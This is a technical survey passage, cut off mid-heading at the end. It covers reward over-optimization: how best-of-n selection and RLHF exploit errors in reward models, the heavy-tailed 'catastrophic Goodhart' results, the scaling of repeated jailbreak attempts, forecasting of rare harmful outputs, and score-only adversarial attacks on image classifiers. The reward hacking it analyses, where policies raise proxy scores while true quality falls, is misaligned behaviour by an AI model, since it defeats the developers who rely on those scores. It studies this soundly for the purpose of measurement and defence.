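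Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, but RLHF doesn't have this limit. If training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(S/β), where S is the answer's score, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the base policy never gives still has probability zero, but the sizes of the score differences now matter. Suppose β is 1, one bad answer has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and all other answers have the same score. If the bad answer scores 5 points above the rest, the ideal policy gives it about 1.5% of the time. If it scores 10 points above them, the ideal policy gives it about 69% of the time. Best-of-n would return it equally often in both cases.

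## When does choosing among more options make the choice worse?

In the normal case worked out above, best-of-n returned a better answer each time n grew, even when error made up nine-tenths of the winning score. That result assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and are no larger on bad answers than on good ones. If either assumption fails, the true value of the chosen answer can rise and then fall as n grows, sometimes below that of a random pick.

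### What a very high score implies

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers to a question are correct (R = 1) and the rest are wrong (R = 0). The evaluator gives each answer a score equal to R plus a random error that doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. An answer with a score of s is then either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is correct are the base odds, 3 to 7, multiplied by p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the probability density of the error.

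The tail of the error decides what happens to this ratio at high scores. With a normal error of standard deviation 1, the ratio is e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit. In a Laplace distribution, the density falls by the same factor with every further point, so the ratio is constant (about 2.7 if the scale is 1). Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. There the ratio climbs to about 3.1 and then sinks back towards 1, because an error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 99. The chance that an answer is correct, given its score, is:

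| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error (t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 54% | 57% |
| 4 | 93% | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 54% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 54% | 31% |

Best-of-n with a large n returns answers from the bottom rows. Gui and colleagues proved the general version for any bounded R and any independent error whose tail eventually follows one of three patterns. With normal error, the winner's average true value slowly approaches the maximum R as n grows. With Laplace error, it levels off between the base policy's average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the base policy's average, so if best-of-n beats a random pick at any n, some finite n is best and every sufficiently large n is worse.

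They also found that a higher score never indicates a worse answer exactly when the logarithm of the error's density never curves upwards, as with the normal and Laplace distributions. For any error that breaks this condition, the expected R falls as the score rises for some pair of true values.

### Errors that are larger on bad answers

In the table, the evaluator's errors had the same distribution for correct and wrong answers. Suppose instead that the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 on correct answers and 2 on wrong ones. An answer that scores 1.3 then has a 50% chance of being correct, one that scores 4 has a 7% chance, and one that scores 6 has about a 0.03% chance. A random answer is correct 30% of the time, so when n is large, picking the highest-scoring answer is far worse than picking one at random, even though the errors have no heavy tail.

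Gui and colleagues proved that if an evaluator's error is normal and its spread σ depends on an answer's true value R, then as n grows, best-of-n ends up returning answers with whatever true value has the largest spread. The log-probability of an error of size s is roughly −s²/(2σ²), so a difference in σ changes the log-odds in proportion to s², while a one-point lead in R changes them only in proportion to s. At high enough scores, a larger spread therefore always outweighs a lead in R. If the evaluator were least reliable on mediocre answers, best-of-n would end up returning a mediocre answer.

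Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the same situation as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 log n). Let μ_c and σ_c be the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w those of the incorrect answers' scores. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones have the larger spread, the two maxima meet at about

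n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 260 when the spread gap is 0.3 and about 270,000 when it is 0.2, so a small mistake in measuring the spreads can change n* by a factor of a thousand.

The formula for n* also gives only a rough estimate of the best n. Suppose half of the answers are correct, correct answers have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer 50% of the time at n = 1, peaks at about 71% at n = 15, and falls to 64% at n = 260, 51% at n = 3,000 and 43% at n = 10,000. The formula puts n* at about 260, far above the best n, partly because √(2 log n) is too high at ordinary values of n. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale and not an exact optimum, although it was close to the best n in their own simulations.

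### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The KL penalty that developers use in RLHF to limit how much a policy exploits the evaluator can fail if the scores have a heavy tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

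One can build such a policy by picking a very high threshold and making answers that score above it slightly more common. Suppose the base policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. If a new policy gives answers that score above 1,000 one time in 100, rather than one time in a billion, the average score rises by about 15 points and the KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers that score above 1,000,000 one time in 10,000, the average rises by about 150 points and the divergence falls to 0.003 nats. For a fixed frequency of high-scoring answers, the gain grows in proportion to the threshold, while the divergence grows only with the threshold's logarithm. With a light tail, where scores exceed t with probability e^(−t), using answers above 1,000 to raise the average by 10 points would require a divergence of nearly 10 nats.

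If the true value R has a light tail, a policy this close to the base policy can hardly change the average R. The score then goes to infinity while users get answers no better than the base policy's, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". The proof doesn't require R and the error E to be independent, but it only shows that such policies exist, and RLHF might not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that under a fixed penalty on KL divergence, the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, and R might then rise. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some RLHF does, because a policy can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme.

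A bounded or light-tailed score prevents this failure. Compressing scores into a fixed range would therefore protect RLHF, though not best-of-n. It can also do harm. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, capping the reward of a trading program rewarded for profit would remove its incentive to seek very large gains and avoid very large losses.

They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of R, and R has no upper limit, the average R under the ideal policy grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. This happens because the policy's weight on each answer, e^(S/β), equals e^(R/β) × e^(E/β). Since R and E are independent, the second factor doesn't affect how strongly the policy selects for R, which is the same as if the evaluator made no errors.

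Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores are heavy-tailed, using two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The first model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then used a gradient-based search to find inputs that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced this input 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points while diverging from the base policy by 13 nats, as much as best-of-1,700,000 sampling does. They acknowledge that a stronger search might still find a heavy tail.

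Light-tailed scores don't settle the matter, because the reassuring result also needs independence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured over-optimization with reward models of their own, and Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that those models' errors depended on R. Their own counterexample is simple. R is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 if R lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of R and its tail is light, but nearly all of the very high scores belong to answers with R between −1 and 1. The average R of the top answers therefore stays bounded however high the threshold. (They give its limit as 0. It should be 1, since the better answers in that range need smaller errors to reach the threshold.)

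### Finding the best n

Khalaf and colleagues use "hacking threshold" for the setting beyond which the true value falls while the score keeps rising. In their toy example, an answer's true value is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is its score quantile. The value peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the highest scores. If the best answer is worth 1, a random answer is worth 0.19 on average. Best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n random answers, averages 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then drops to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

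They claim that the true value, as a function of n, has at most one turning point whenever R is bounded, which is too strong. Suppose a grader's lowest-scoring 50% of answers are wrong, the next 40% right, the next 9.99% wrong, and the top 0.01% right. Best-of-n then returns a right answer 40% of the time at n = 1, 60% at n = 3, 1% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues proved the correct version, that the true value under best-of-n can't have more turning points than the curve of average true value against score quantile. If that curve rises once and then falls, a developer can safely stop at the first n where one more option doesn't help. If it has several turning points, stopping there may miss a better, larger n.

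To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues need true values for a sample of answers, for example from an evaluator that takes more resources to run. They solve for the n at which the true value stops rising. They also tune a softer method that draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λS), where S is the answer's score and λ controls how strongly high scores count. At λ = 0 all n answers are equally likely to be picked, and at very large λ the method becomes best-of-n.

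The researchers tested the methods on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, after reversing the scores at the top so that better summaries there scored lower. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, the tuned soft method did about 10% better than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Because they introduced the fault themselves, the test shows that tuning works but not how common such faults are.

Their more realistic test used a reward model trained on human preferences as the source of true values. They trained small evaluators with 44 million parameters on that model's preferences, in some cases after flipping a quarter of the labels at random. Each evaluator then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some evaluators, the true value of the chosen answer rose and then fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. Others disagreed with the true values from the start, and with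 those it was best not to select at all.

### How often more options hurt

Gui and colleagues first checked their theory on simulated evaluators. In their main simulations, they combined nine error distributions with six strengths of correlation between S and R, and simulated 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination, with n up to 512. No normal or Laplace error produced a reliable downturn. Student's t-distributions with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom produced one at every correlation. A stronger correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller but didn't remove it.

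In 12 further simulations, the error was normally distributed but its size depended on R. When better answers had larger errors, the chosen answer's true value was highest at n = 512 in all six cases. When worse answers had larger errors, the true value began to fall as n grew in four of the six cases. In the worst of these, it dropped by 1.94 on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73, and best-of-n did worse than a random pick.

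Real evaluators did better. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and had four reward models score the same answers. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none showed a statistically reliable decline as the number of answers rose to 256. The same was true on a set of school arithmetic problems.

The clear failure came when the researchers gave a reward model called Tulu only the answer, without the question. Its best n fell from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 the share of correct answers was 6 percentage points below its peak. When they replaced the question with a placeholder but kept the usual chat format, the decline was under one point and could have been chance, so the missing question doesn't fully explain the drop. They think the changed format may have caused the errors, in which case the reward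 model failed on a kind of input it didn't see in training.

They then tested 13 reward models on five tasks using PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four base policies. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were on average at least as good as a random answer. All six exceptions came from MBPP+, a set of programming tasks. Eurus-RM-7B did best at n = 2 and lost 6 points by n = 32. Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B did worse with any selection than with none, losing 17, 17 and 8 points by n = 32. If this Starling model is the one that Kwa and colleagues tested, a reward model with light-tailed scores on ordinary text still tended to score incorrect programs above correct ones.

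Yano and colleagues believe the problem may be much more common. They used a dataset covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, and scored the answers with six reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which eventually makes best-of-n fail. For some evaluators and tasks, accuracy fell as n grew.

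The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Gui and colleagues looked at averages over many prompts with n up to 32 or 256, while Yano and colleagues could look at single problems with n in the thousands. A larger spread among incorrect answers also doesn't show that best-of-n fails at an n a developer would use, since n* can easily be in the hundreds of thousands. The evidence so far suggests that with fairly good reward models and n below a few hundred, more options usually help or make little difference, though programming is an exception for some evaluators.

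Yano and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require true values. They fit two normal distributions to the scores collected so far, assume that the one with the higher mean is that of the correct answers, and stop drawing when n reaches the estimated n*. This gave more correct answers than best-of-n and took fewer draws when tested with the reward model that failed most often, on the problems where accuracy declined. It can't help in the 11% of cases where incorrect answers have the higher average score, and may stop the search too early in some of them.

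### What a benchmark or a pool of answers can miss

Ranking accuracy can't show whether best-of-n will eventually fail. In the example where correct answers had a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones had 0 and 1.3, the evaluator ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 73% of the time. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves this accuracy unchanged. But as n grows, the original evaluator comes to choose a wrong answer almost every time, while the one with swapped deviations comes to choose a correct answer almost every time. Yano and colleagues point out that ranking accuracy determines only whether two options are better than one, while the tails of the score distributions determine what happens at large n.

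A benchmark average gives the top-scoring answers almost no weight, but in practice evaluators that do badly on those answers may also do badly on average. On the PPE data, Gui and colleagues used the evaluator's performance on its top-scoring answers to predict where limiting n would help, with an accuracy of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Predictions from ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972, which is not reliably different. Predictions from the spread of the highest scores, without knowledge of which answers were correct, reached only 0.355. This is a reason to be careful with evidence like that of Kwa and colleagues, who examined the distribution of scores but not of errors.

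Testing best-of-n directly on a pool of answers measures an evaluator only on the answers it selects, but this works only for n up to the size of the pool. Suppose two evaluators differ only in their top 1 in 100,000 answers. Their chances of returning a correct answer differ by at most 0.3 percentage points at n = 256, but by as much as 63 at n = 100,000. A developer with 256 answers to each prompt can't tell the two evaluators apart, and adding more prompts mostly makes the estimates for n up to 256 more precise.

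Fitting a distribution to the scores to extend the curve doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, selection was still producing better answers at n = 512 when the errors followed a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, although that distribution's heavy tail means the true value must eventually return to the base policy's average. With normal errors the true value would keep rising, but few tests could distinguish the two distributions from a few hundred scores.

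## How fast does exploitation grow with search power?

A wider search is more likely to reach an evaluator's errors, so a developer needs to know how the true value of the result changes as the search grows. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this carefully for reward models, and their fitted curves give the point at which more optimization starts to do harm. Other researchers have fitted growth curves of a different shape to deliberate attacks.

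### Gold scores and a riddle

The gold model that supplied R was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompt, and labelled 100,000 pairs by marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO. They shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

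With both methods, the gold score averaged over many prompts rose smoothly and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Scores on single prompts were much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above the correct one, so its scores are an imperfect measure of true value in these experiments.

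### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The average gold score was close to

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had only seen results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the base policy, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. A version with a finite slope there was worse at predicting results at larger distances.

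The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This gives d = a/(2b) and a peak height of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper's appendix gives a/(2b) as the height, but that is the position.) If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats. For best-of-n, this distance corresponds to an n of about 1,400. The formula then gives these gold scores:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
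|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 |

The curve is flat around its peak. A developer who stopped at n = 100 would get 94% of the best possible gain with a fourteenth of the work needed to reach the peak, and one who continued to n = 60,000 would lose only 7% of that gain. The gold score falls back to the base policy's score at d = 5, where n is about 200 billion.

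For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that value of d. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, a small change in b moves it a lot. With a = 1, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20 nats when b = 0.4 and 7.4 nats when b = 0.5.

The normal case from earlier, where R and E are independent and both normal, helps explain the two constants. In that case the gold score is proportional to m, the expected highest of n standard normal draws. For n = 10, 100 and 10,000, m is 1.30, 1.32 and 1.34 times d, so the gold score rises almost linearly with d and b is close to zero. Gao and colleagues interpret a similarly, attributing the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score to selection for noise. They attribute b mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Since the gold score did fall,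 the errors can't all have been normal and independent of R.

### Larger reward models and more data

With both methods, b fell as the proxy grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of proxy, so a larger proxy only delayed the peak and made it higher. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy therefore exploited the proxy no faster, though Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

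More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but its effect on a and b was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula for the effect of data. In its model, the true values of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a policy learns about them only from M comparisons. The paper proves two upper limits on the gain over the base policy, and the smaller one applies. First, a policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K). Second, if a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This is because the comparisons include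 at most 2M answers, the policy has no information about any others, and even the best relevant answer among them is on average worth at most this much more than a typical one.

A developer should therefore let K grow in proportion to log M. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is roughly log n − 1, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons can use an n about ten times as large. The result improves much less, since doubling the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises √(log M) by less than 3%.

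Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish between the two. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The pattern also held when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential weighting that an ideal policy would follow under a KL penalty, though they didn't train a policy in this test.

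### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

Reinforcement learning had to move much further from the base policy than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score, and it also moved much further before that score began to fall. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy that the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

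Some of this movement has nothing to do with the score. Suppose that at ten points in an answer the base policy is equally likely to write "but" or "however", and training happens to make the chatbot always write "but". The KL divergence rises by 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats, the same as under best-of-2,800 sampling, but the answers are no better or worse. A small change in the right place can also alter a chatbot's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing two runs of the same method but a poor common scale for different methods.

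The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but then peaked at a higher gold score. A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the base policy. It only made the policy settle earlier, which had the same effect as stopping training sooner. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

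### Newer reward models

More recent experiments have found the same rise and fall with quite different evaluators. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on training with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

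*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two stories is better. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with them 79% of the time on stories it hadn't seen. The smaller judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each round of training, the policy wrote two new stories, a judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write that story. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. This agrees with the earlier finding on proxy size.

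But the most accurate judges were often not the best ones to train against. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test than judges that gave only a verdict, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold Elo rating (calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess). In one comparison, with judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. An untrained reasoning judge, which was much less accurate, produced a policy rated 542 at step 460.

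Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on test data would hold up equally well under optimization. Raychev and colleagues' results make that harder to believe as a general rule. However, the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, and the gold model gave only verdicts, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges that did the same. A smaller follow-up that used a different judge as the reference was inconclusive.

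A reward model's own scores are also a poor guide to how far it has been exploited. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-n test with n up to 405. The model trained in the standard way on preference pairs gave its selected answers the highest scores of the three, but those answers had the lowest gold scores.

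### Retraining the reward model

Developers who repeat the repair mentioned earlier, retraining the reward model on the policy's newest answers, call this iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gold score is

k × (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The gain from k rounds over a single round is b·d·log k. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, a single round reaches its peak of 1.36, and four rounds would reach 3.24. The prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

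Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, which best-of-n would need an n of about e^201 to reach. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization always remained.

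The best variant trained each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the base policy every time. Part of its advantage came from having more data. But variants that kept the amount of data constant also did far better than a single round, so fresh data on the policy's own answers must have helped too. In the variant closest to the formula's assumptions, each round continued from the previous policy. That policy over-optimized in the early rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This result suggests that developers can't count on a new reward model to repair a damaged policy, but it isn't a clean test of the formula, because each round was long enough to over-optimize by itself.

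Retraining might even make the errors worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns, an effect standard training ignores. They show mathematically that accounting for this effect would add a term to each answer's reward that discourages answers the reward model currently overrates. Without the term, the policy can drift towards poor answers with high scores, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the errors. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values. Adding an approximate version of the term prevented it, including in a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model.

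This may not conflict with the improvement that Wolf and colleagues saw. Gauthier and colleagues assume that each reward model learns only from the current policy's answers. But the best variant in the four-round experiment kept all the older data, which should make it harder for a new reward model to lose what an earlier one had learned.

### Repeated attempts by an attacker

An attacker's success keeps rising with more samples instead of rising and then falling, because the attacker can recognize a bad answer and keep it. When many good answers outscore a bad one, best-of-n with a large n almost never returns the bad answer, but an attacker who draws more answers from the same policy becomes more likely to find it.

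If a single attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But researchers who averaged over many prompts found a slower power law, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts was close to a·k^(−b). When that success rate is near 1, its negative logarithm is nearly the same as the share of cases in which every attempt fails. The pattern appeared both when language models tried to solve mathematics problems and when testers tried to get chatbots to give forbidden answers.

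Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the variation between prompts. On each prompt, failure did shrink exponentially, but a few prompts had extremely small p and these dominated the average once the easier ones had succeeded. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The main step is the integral

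∫ (1 − p)^k · C·p^(b−1) dp ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where C is a constant and Γ is the gamma function.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes simulations in which p follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 4. The average p is then 9.1%. We can compare this with a case where every prompt has a p of exactly 9.1%:

| Attempts per prompt | Success if all prompts have the same p | Success if p varies |
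|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 96% |

When p varies across prompts, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of failures by a factor of only about 2.5. Someone who assumed that all prompts had the same p would greatly overestimate how quickly an attacker gets through the remaining ones. Assuming a power law can lead to the opposite mistake. Llama 3 8B, one of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, had no prompts with an extremely small p, and the testers succeeded on every prompt sooner than a power law would predict.

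Both papers estimate the distribution of p from a limited number of attempts and use it to predict success over many more. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms. But the fitted distribution describes only the sampled prompts, and a different set may have a different exponent.

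### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may have no failures to count. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) handle this case by measuring the probability that the model responds to each test query with the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They then extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log Q often shrinks as a power of n, where Q is the probability that only 1 query in n exceeds.

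Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that Q is e^(−10), or about 0.005%, for the top 1 query in 100, and e^(−5), or 0.7%, for the top 1 in 1,000. The logarithm of Q halves with this tenfold increase in n. If that pattern continues, Q will be e^(−2.5), or 8%, for the top 1 in 10,000 and 29% for the top 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then probably produce the behaviour in more than a quarter of tries, even though every query in the test produced it less than once in 100 tries on average.

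Jones and colleagues tested this with queries that sought dangerous information from several versions of the chatbot Claude. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, their method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the queries. The method also worked for ordinary use. They gave a model thousands of instructions for everyday jobs such as sales or medical advice, and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of these instructions. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average.

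The forecasts use only the ten largest probabilities in the test, so they depend on which queries it includes. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that an attacker may violate this assumption by changing tactics in response to the model. Best-of-n satisfies this kind of assumption because all its answers come from the same base policy, but reinforcement learning doesn't, because training shifts the distribution. In this respect, reinforcement learning is more like an attacker who uses the result of each attempt to choose the next than one who keeps trying at random.

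## How much can a search find when it sees only scores?

Best-of-n draws every answer in the same way, however badly the earlier ones scored. A search that uses each score to decide what to try next may find an error in far fewer attempts, even if it has no other information about the evaluator. The best-known measurements of this come from attacks on image classifiers, and one of the attack methods is also used to train chatbots by reinforcement learning.

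### Estimating a gradient from scores

Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the gradient for their panda photograph from the classifier's weights. An attacker without the weights could estimate it by changing one pixel value at a time and seeing how the score changes. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so testing each one in both directions would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used 50 queries per gradient estimate. They changed all the pixels at once in a random direction, multiplied that direction by the resulting score, and averaged the products over many directions.

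Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, which are both 0, and the classifier's score is 3a + b. The gradient is then (3, 1). An attacker who doesn't know the formula can try four directions:

| Direction | Score | Score × direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | 2 | (2, −2) |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | (2, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | (4, 4) |

The average of the last column is (3, 1), which is the gradient. In general, let x be the current image, σ the size of the change, and δ₁ to δₙ random directions drawn from a standard normal distribution. The estimate is

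(1/(nσ)) × Σ S(x + σδᵢ) δᵢ.

This method is a form of natural evolution strategies. Ilyas and colleagues drew the directions in opposite pairs to make the estimate less noisy. They then moved every pixel a small step according to the sign of the estimate and repeated the process, keeping each pixel within 0.05 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1.

Fifty scores can't determine all 268,203 components of the gradient. If the score is roughly linear over small changes, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The attack still works because the random parts of the steps mostly cancel, while the small useful part adds up over hundreds of steps.

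The target was a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each test image, the attacker had to make the classifier assign a particular wrong label, chosen at random. Ilyas and colleagues also tried settings in which the classifier revealed less:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
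| Only the top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Only the top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

One commercial image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 with full scores and about $6,500 with only labels. The researchers also attacked Google's commercial labelling service, which showed scores for only some labels, and got it to label a photograph of skiers "dog".

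### Searching without a gradient

A score-only attacker doesn't have to estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that changes a randomly placed square of the image and checks the classifier's scores. The search keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label shrinks, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

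They tested this on three ImageNet classifiers with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The search failed on at most 0.3% of images and took 197, 73 and 31 queries on average when it succeeded. These numbers aren't comparable with the 11,550 above, because here any wrong label counted as a success. For one of the classifiers the median was a single query, because the search starts from a pattern of random vertical stripes and that pattern alone was enough on at least half of the images.

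Attackers who have the classifier's weights sometimes do worse than attackers who see only its scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits whose gradients give little useful information. With the same limit on the size of the change, the classifier was still correct on 36.0% of images after a gradient-based attack with 100 random restarts, but on only 2.4% after the square search. So a training run that uses only scores is not always at a disadvantage.

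### The same estimator in reinforcement learning

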